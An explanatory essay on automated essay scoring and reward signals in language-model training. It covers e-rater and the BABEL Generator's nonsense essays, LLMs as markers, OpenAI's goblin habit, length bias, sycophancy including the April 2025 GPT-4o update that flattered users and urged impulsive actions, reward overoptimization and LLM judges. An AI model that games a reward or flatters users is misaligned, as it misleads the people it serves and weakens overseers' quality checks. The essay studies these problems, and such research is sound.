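The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools use for admissions. In its traditional procedure, two trained readers each gave an essay a single holistic score, for overall quality, on a six-point scale. If the two scores differed by more than one point, a third reader resolved the difference.

The difference between "adequate" and "strong" development is hard to put into words, so trainers usually give markers sample essays for each score and explain why each earned it. Trainees then mark essays whose scores the trainers have already agreed on, and anyone too harsh or too lenient gets more practice. During live marking, supervisors compare different markers' scores for the same essay.

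Example responses matter even when the rubric is public. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) point out in *Inside the Scorer* that markers of BESTEP, a Taiwanese English test, use the published rubric but first attend workshops with real test responses. An LLM given only the rubric lacks this training.

Exam boards also changed the tests to make readers' scores agree. Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* describes an early US exam that offered several questions and allowed an hour for an essay of about 350 words. Its readers' scores agreed poorly. After the Second World War, examiners improved agreement by setting one question, using a holistic rubric and allowing much less time.

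### What agreement proves

In the late 1990s, Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* reported average agreement of about 92%, both between human readers and between readers and e-rater, ETS's scoring engine. Such figures depend on what counts as agreement. If scores one point apart count, a marker who gives every essay a 4 will agree 92% of the time with a colleague who gives 92% of essays a 3, 4 or 5.

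Stricter measures of agreement can't show that markers are judging the right thing. Suppose two markers' scores are A = T + a and B = T + b, where T is whatever both markers respond to, and a and b are unrelated errors. If T has a variance of 0.8 and each error has a variance of 0.2, the scores correlate at 0.8, whether T is writing quality, length or a mixture of the two. If T correlates with quality at only 0.5, each marker's scores correlate with quality at about 0.45. Any effect of length on the scores beyond its connection with quality is construct-irrelevant variance that the markers share.

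Two e-rater researchers, Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein, acknowledged this problem in 2006. In a passage that Perelman quotes, they noted that a program that scored essays only by length could agree with human readers almost as often as the readers agreed with each other, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

One analysis at ETS tested how well e-rater predicted a candidate's score at another sitting of the exam, where that score was based on at least four human ratings. This reduces the influence of one lucky essay or one harsh reader, but similarly trained readers may reward length on both occasions. Evidence from outside the exam is more informative. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) checked both human and e-rater scores against writing that students had done for their courses.

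### How much length predicts

Perelman combined several College Board reports, a 2010 study by Milo Beckman and data from his own tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to calculate how much of the variance in human scores essay length could predict on each test. Length predicted 40% to 60% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.77) when candidates had 25 minutes, about 20% (0.45) when they had an hour, and 10% or less (0.32 or less) when they had 72 hours. He also cites a 1990 study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length predicted only 1.7% of the variance.

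Perelman concludes that length predicts scores so well mainly because short tests ask people to write about subjects they have hardly considered. His comparison can't isolate the effect of time, because the tests also differed in their candidates and questions. Word limits are a further complication, because if everyone writes between 2,000 and 2,500 words, length varies too little to predict scores well, even if the markers like long essays.

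A high correlation between length and score also doesn't prove that markers reward length itself. Longer essays may have better content, since a candidate with more to say will probably write more in 25 minutes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to lengthen essays without improving them and see whether the scores rise.

### An engine fitted to the markers' scores

Computers have scored essays since 1966, and ETS began using e-rater in 1999 for the GMAT, a business-school admissions test. To build such an engine, developers take essays that people have already scored, have a program count features of each one, and choose weights that bring the engine's scores close to the human ones. In simplified form:

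score = w₀ + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

If longer essays got higher human scores, any feature that increases with length can earn a positive weight, regardless of why the readers preferred those essays. Perelman lists what e-rater 2.0 counted for each quality:

| Quality | What the engine counted |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Parts such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, with no credit for more than three main points |
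| Development | Average number of words in each part |
| Vocabulary | Length and rarity of words |
| Relevance | Similarity of the words to those in essays already scored |
| Grammar and style | Detected errors, repetition and other countable features |

Together, the measures of organisation and development largely measure length, because the number of parts in an essay multiplied by their average length is its word count. Perelman reports that Attali and Donald Powers, also of ETS, found in 2008 that they could replace both measures with the word count.

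In a well-organised essay, as a rubric defines it, the parts support one another. E-rater instead gave credit for following the structure of a five-paragraph essay. That structure may be a fair indicator of good organisation as long as weak writers tend to leave out conclusions or supporting points, but a candidate can include every expected part without making a coherent argument.

### Essays written to mislead the engine

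ETS itself tested this weakness in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), which compared e-rater with human readers on essays designed to mislead it. According to the US National Council of Teachers of English, the study invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved.

The team concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. One weakness was repeated text. In a later chapter, also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that ETS responded by having e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human readers without a machine score.

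The 2001 study used human scores as its standard, so it could not reveal mistakes that e-rater shared with the human readers. Evaluations of the toxicity classifiers had the same limitation.

Perelman later helped build the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* describes a 2014 demonstration in which one of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a writing-tutor program that used the same scoring technology as the GMAT's automated second reader. Perelman says in *BABEL Generator* that the program's essays consistently received high scores from every scoring engine his team tried, including e-rater, which they accessed through an ETS practice website.

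The 5.4 is a single result from a practice website, not from a live exam with human readers, but it shows that an essay did not have to make sense to get a near-perfect score from the engine.

### Safeguards and real candidates

The testing bodies replied partly by pointing out that people mark essays alongside the machine. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a "check score" procedure for the GRE, in which one person and e-rater each score the essay. If the two scores are close enough, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second person marks the essay and the candidate receives the average of the two human scores.

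The procedure protects against errors that only the machine makes, but not errors it learned from readers. If a person gives a nonsense essay 1 and e-rater gives it 5, another reader scores it because of the gap. If that reader also gives it 1, the final score is 1, so e-rater's mistake adds some marking time but doesn't affect the candidate. But if a long, dull essay deserves a 3, and the reader and e-rater both give it 4 because of its length, the 4 stands.

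Another safeguard is to flag suspect essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), of ETS, developed a flag for essays generated by BABEL, and write that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and rely partly on outsiders to find weaknesses. *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes the approach as a classifier trained on both nonsense and good-faith essays. ETS received a patent for it in December 2023. Perelman objected, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, that a flag for BABEL essays solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate could run the generator during the exam. He had built the generator to show that students could add the features an engine counts to any essay, however incoherent.

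Defenders of automated scoring call such essays "bad faith writing" and say they reveal little about how real candidates write. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center replies that it is also bad faith to make students present arguments to software that can't understand them.

Real candidates can benefit from the gap between the features and the standard without writing nonsense. TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes* quotes a statement in which ETS suggests that memorised passages may help explain why human and machine scores differed more for essays from mainland China. Human readers who notice that a passage is somewhat off topic may mark it down, while e-rater gives it a high score because it is grammatical and well structured.

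### LLMs as markers

An LLM can mark an essay without being fitted to human scores. Researchers usually measure its agreement with people by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Consistent harshness lowers QWK. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an LLM always gives exactly one point less. The mean squared difference is 1, and the mean squared difference expected by chance is 3, so QWK is only about 0.67 even though the LLM ranks every essay correctly.

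In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608. At each university, an average of the three models' marks gave the best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

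Human markers do not always agree closely either. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two markers on compulsory UK psychology units. The best single model's rank correlation with human marks fell within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but just below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43).

All three models kept their marks too close to the middle. When human marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Stretching the marks to match the human spread increased the average error, because it stretched the mistakes as well.

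The three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is not evidence that a mark is right. But each assignment had only one final human mark. If that mark was too low, all three models would appear to have erred upwards even if they had judged the work correctly, so some of the shared error may come from the human marks.

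Agreement was weaker still on American school essays. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) gave six GPT and Llama models the question, the rubric and the essay. On two essay sets from a standard benchmark, two human raters had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.72 with each other, while no model exceeded about 0.30 with either rater. Some correlations between model and human scores reached 0.57, so part of the disagreement came from how harshly the models marked and how much of the scale they used.

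The results are better for some exams. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found average errors of 2.66 to 4.97 points on a 27-point scale for Estonian essays. The LLMs' total scores fell between the lowest and highest human scores more than half the time for 9th-grade essays, but less often for 12th-grade essays.

### Whether a more detailed rubric helps

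Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four smaller LLMs mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, using the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word version or no rubric. Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was around 0.6, compared with a typical 0.8 to 0.9 between experts. Three models did better with a rubric than without one, but the full version improved QWK by less than 0.01 over the short one. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, which made its performance worse.

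Corsi and colleagues also compared prompts with no rubric, brief grade boundaries and each university's full rubric. The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points and made almost no difference to Claude or GPT. The best overall prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and the best for GPT contained only the brief boundaries. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle didn't improve any model's marking.

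Detail did help in one setting that Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested. They compared prompts that only named the qualities to score, or asked for a single overall score, with prompts that contained the full rubric. These are the QWK values for Llama 3.1 70B, their strongest model:

| Task | Brief prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
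| One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| Three separate qualities | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Six separate qualities | 0.321 | 0.235 |

All five models that Kucia and colleagues tested agreed better with people on the overall score when they had the full rubric. Some of this gain may come from less harsh marking. The rubric moved Llama's average score from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below. On the task with six qualities, the rubric made the marking harsher, from 0.66 points below the human average to 0.83 below.

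A longer rubric adds descriptions, but it doesn't show where one score ends and the next begins. Human markers learn that from examples. When Mathew and colleagues added two essays with their human scores to the prompt, agreement improved modestly for only some models and datasets. Markers see far more than two essays in training, so this result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from more examples.

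Listing criteria separately doesn't guarantee that a model judges them separately. Huang and colleagues altered the internal activity of 25 small models while they scored English test responses, including some with deliberately worsened grammar. If a model judges grammar and vocabulary separately, increasing the activity associated with good grammar should raise the scores of those responses more than increasing the activity associated with good vocabulary. It did, but the difference was only about 2% of the effect. Human markers may show a similar halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises their scores on every criterion. The 25 models weren't trained to follow instructions, so commercial LLMs may behave differently.

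### Which surface features still moved the score

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the writing, including word count, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The main patterns in these features, with university as an additional predictor, explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged machine marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. Averaging the marks of three models removes some random variation, which inflates the machine figure, but the figure for single models was still 32.0% to 36.5%. Random differences between human markers would also lower the human figure.

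The component combining length and information density was the strongest predictor of both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity predicted only the machine marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) lists length among the features that influenced the AI systems "unlike human examiners". The full study doesn't support that contrast for length, since longer and denser assignments also got higher marks from people.

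In the school essays, by contrast, Mathew and colleagues found that human scores rose strongly with length, while the LLMs were relatively generous to short, underdeveloped essays that answered the question. The LLMs also deducted more than human scorers did for small language errors in otherwise strong essays. After reading cases of large disagreement, the team suggested that LLMs mark more literally than people, but they could not test this explanation with their datasets.

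Other studies also found that LLMs were strict about language. Kucia and colleagues' models often gave much lower marks for grammar and conventions than human raters did. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that informal wording and non-native phrasing consistently lowered essay marks. Some of these deductions may be right in an exam meant to test English, but in one meant to test the quality of an argument, they penalise students for something the exam isn't meant to measure.

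Some LLM systems resist the tricks that worked on older engines. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM system that scores written answers about hypothetical situations. Meaningless padding did not raise its scores, duplicated text generally lowered them, and sophisticated writing had little effect. The study covered only one system and one kind of test, but it shows that an LLM scorer does not have to reward length alone.

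A rubric can also favour polish when people apply it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three specialists in Korean score six student essays and 24 LLM essays on 16 criteria. The LLM essays scored an average of 18.35 points higher out of 100, and 44.7% of that gap came from two criteria, spelling norms and a suitable level of formality. All three raters gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling norms, so that criterion could not distinguish a good LLM essay from a poor one. The sample is very small, and the raters had helped write the rubric.

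## ChatGPT's goblins and the reward signal that favoured them

Reinforcement learning finds which outputs earn a high reward by trial and error, much as a student might guess which features a scoring engine counts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT picked up a habit of mentioning goblins this way.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming, because the words appeared in harmless metaphors and no evaluation score had dropped.

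Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The standing instructions for that personality told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in frequency:

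(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. This doesn't prove that a reward was responsible, because the instructions asked for playful language, and people who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

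Since both sets of answers came from the same tasks, users' taste for fantasy games can't explain the difference in reward. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The comparison also can't show that the word itself raised the reward, because answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Engineers could test this by changing "goblin" to "glitch" in a finished answer and scoring it again, much as researchers cut the watermark out of the horse pictures, but OpenAI reports no such test.

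OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of grader produced the signal. It may have been a reward model trained on people's choices, in which case the preference for goblins could have come from the annotators. Or it may have been an LLM judge applying a written description of the personality, and the preference could have come from how the judge interpreted "nerdy". The account comes entirely from OpenAI and relies on internal data that outsiders can't check.

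### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet goblins became more common without them too. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the instructions during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 2% of answers to 6%, the rate without them might have risen from 0.03% to 0.09%.

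OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under others. Something else in the same training run could also have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested OpenAI's conclusion more directly.

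Developers also reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If rewarded answers mention goblins, a later model can learn the word by imitation, without any reward for using it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

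OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell after the retirement, but this is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit. If the responses that had used the Nerdy personality had simply dropped to the same rate of mentions as the others, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, whatever the cause.

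GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI gave Codex an instruction that suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for relevant ones. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back.

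### How a reward model learns from pairs

Whatever graded the Nerdy answers, a reward model trained on human choices can acquire a taste like this one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training fits these numbers to the choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

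The predicted probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs only one of the two answers mentions a goblin, and annotators choose that answer 600 times. If nothing else in the pairs predicts the choices, the best-fitting bonus w for a goblin satisfies sigmoid(w) = 0.6, so w = log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The annotators may have liked the jokes and hardly noticed the goblins, but the training data contain only their choices.

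Any feature that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones can gain reward like this, unless the data let the model separate it from what the annotators liked. Funny answers without goblins and dull answers with them would help the model do so, but the options people choose between typically differ in many ways at once, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words*.

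Reinforcement learning can then turn a small bonus into a frequent behaviour. Developers usually maximise the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The optimal distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin before training, and nothing else affects the reward. With a bonus of 0.41 and λ = 0.1, the odds of a goblin rise by a factor of about 58, and about 5% of answers mention one. With λ = 0.04, 96% do. Training usually stops short of this optimum, but a model can still end up mentioning goblins in almost every answer even if annotators prefer them only 60% of the time.

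### Longer answers

Researchers had already seen the same thing happen with response length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, then used them to train language models. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

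| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing answers of similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
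| Win rate over the untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. When the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length, the resulting models won about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

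LLMs simulating human annotators determined the win rates, and they may also favour long answers. But that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than those from the model trained on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

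The reward models relied on length much more than the data seemed to justify, since the longer WebGPT answer had won only 55.7% of the time. The team found that the models learned little from most pairs. Their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

One fix was to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained. The method worked best on Stack, where the language model trained with the balanced data wrote much shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens, and beat the ordinary version 57% of the time.

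### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants for a less visible preference, sycophancy, which is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as confirming a mistaken belief. All five were sycophantic. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human choices encouraged the behaviour, the team took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The team fitted a weight to each feature with the same sigmoid formula. These weights predicted the workers' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

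Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the data also rewarded truthfulness. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the preference model used for Claude 2, while using that model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced others. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only source.

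Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow the claim further in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used an LLM grader to compare how strongly the preferred and rejected replies endorsed the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

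Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally reward flattery, because the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points for users' invalid claims about moral or personal matters and 14.2 for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to invalid claims of that kind. Training on Arena votes therefore carries a greater risk of rewarding flattery than the averages suggest.

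### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious case of a misleading reward a year before it explained the goblins. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

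Adding a new reward signal can make training encourage flattery even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer −1 and the new signal, based on ratings, scores it +3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is −0.6 and training discourages flattery, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is +0.2 and training encourages it.

Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night and started a full rollback on the Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look positive.

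The explanation is an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Finding features that nobody has named

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, and OpenAI checked for goblins because a researcher had happened to notice them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require knowing which features to look for. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are readable enough for a person to interpret, and a statistical model can then test which ones predict the annotators' choices.

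An earlier application of this approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six widely used datasets. One was a preference for several paragraphs with headers. In their own analysis of seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while annotators for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets preferred replies without them. Whether a reward signal favours playfulness could therefore depend heavily on whose choices it is based on.

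The same method showed that Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the team reversed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. A similar search might have found the goblins earlier if creature metaphors were common enough in the data to form their own feature.

### How true quality rises and then falls

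A flawed reward can still improve a model for a while. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured when the improvement stops. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the OpenAI team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against a proxy while tracking the gold reward.

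The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, equivalent to choosing from about 150 answers. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

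The team worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A larger policy started from a higher level but over-optimised by about the same amount. Random error in the proxy would slow the rise but not reverse it, so the team attributes the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

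*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

A more recent revision adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Leaving out constants, it is

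gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further benefit and may do harm. The attainable gain grows slowly with more data, as the square root of log M, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises it by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

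All three studies used a model as the standard of true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names this as its main limitation, because the set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intended. If annotators had favoured goblins for the wrong reason, a gold model trained on their choices would have scored goblins highly too, and measured quality would have kept rising as goblins became more common.

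### When users want what the reward favours

Not every preference in this section is an error. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal, since longer answers can be more informative. People who selected the Nerdy personality had asked for playful language, and OpenAI concedes that a single goblin could be charming. If the intended concept was a playful style, a creature metaphor may well be part of it.

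The objection is weaker when it comes to frequency. An annotator comparing two answers may enjoy a goblin in one of them, but can't tell from that comparison how annoying it would be to meet one every day. The annotator's choice also can't justify the goblins that reached users who had never selected Nerdy.

The GPT-4o update is a harder case because its testers did like it. But their approval reflected how the answers felt at the time, and someone can enjoy encouragement to do something impulsive and regret it a week later. OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, added that no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users.

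Personalisation might help, because each user could have a model suited to their own taste, and only those who like goblins would get them. Movva and colleagues predicted choices better when they gave individual annotators their own weights for subjective features. But giving a model more information about a user can also make it too agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

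## Judges on Arena-Hard Auto whose verdicts departed from the rubric

Developers also use LLM judges to rank finished models. Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people asked on Chatbot Arena. For each question, a judge compares the model's answer with a baseline model's, and the benchmark turns the verdicts into a ranking meant to approximate the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such verdicts follow from the rubric the judge receives.

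The four judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are older OpenAI models, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which are open-weight models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. The rubric had five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each one, the judge gave a short justification and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then gave an overall verdict on the same scale, taking into account how much each criterion mattered for the question. The prompt included instructions to use no other criteria and not to favour longer answers or answers that resembled the judge's own.

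### Predicting the verdict from the criteria

Schematic adherence measures how well a judge's criterion scores predict its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues converted every verdict to a number from 1 to 5, then used regression to find the weights that brought this sum closest to the overall verdicts:

b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style

The quality of the fit is

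R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

If the verdicts have a variance of 1.2 and the predictions have a mean squared error of 0.3, R² is 0.75 and 25% of the variance is unexplained. The team also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, so that style, for example, could matter more when both answers are correct. The higher of the two R² values is the judge's schematic adherence.

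| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

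The ranges cover two different sets of compared models. The measure is lenient because the regression uses whatever weights fit best, so a judge that ignored everything except style would have an R² of 1. A high value therefore shows only that the verdict is consistent with the criterion scores, and those scores could be wrong.

Scores on different criteria were also strongly correlated. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, and conclude that the judges could not tell the criteria apart and that rankings based on such verdicts can be largely noise.

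### Why the ranking looked precise

Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. It then gives each model a single Elo-style rating, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression after this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance.

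They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. For example, one rating per model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arena-Hard Auto's judge compares every model only with the baseline, so its data could not reveal such a cycle anyway.

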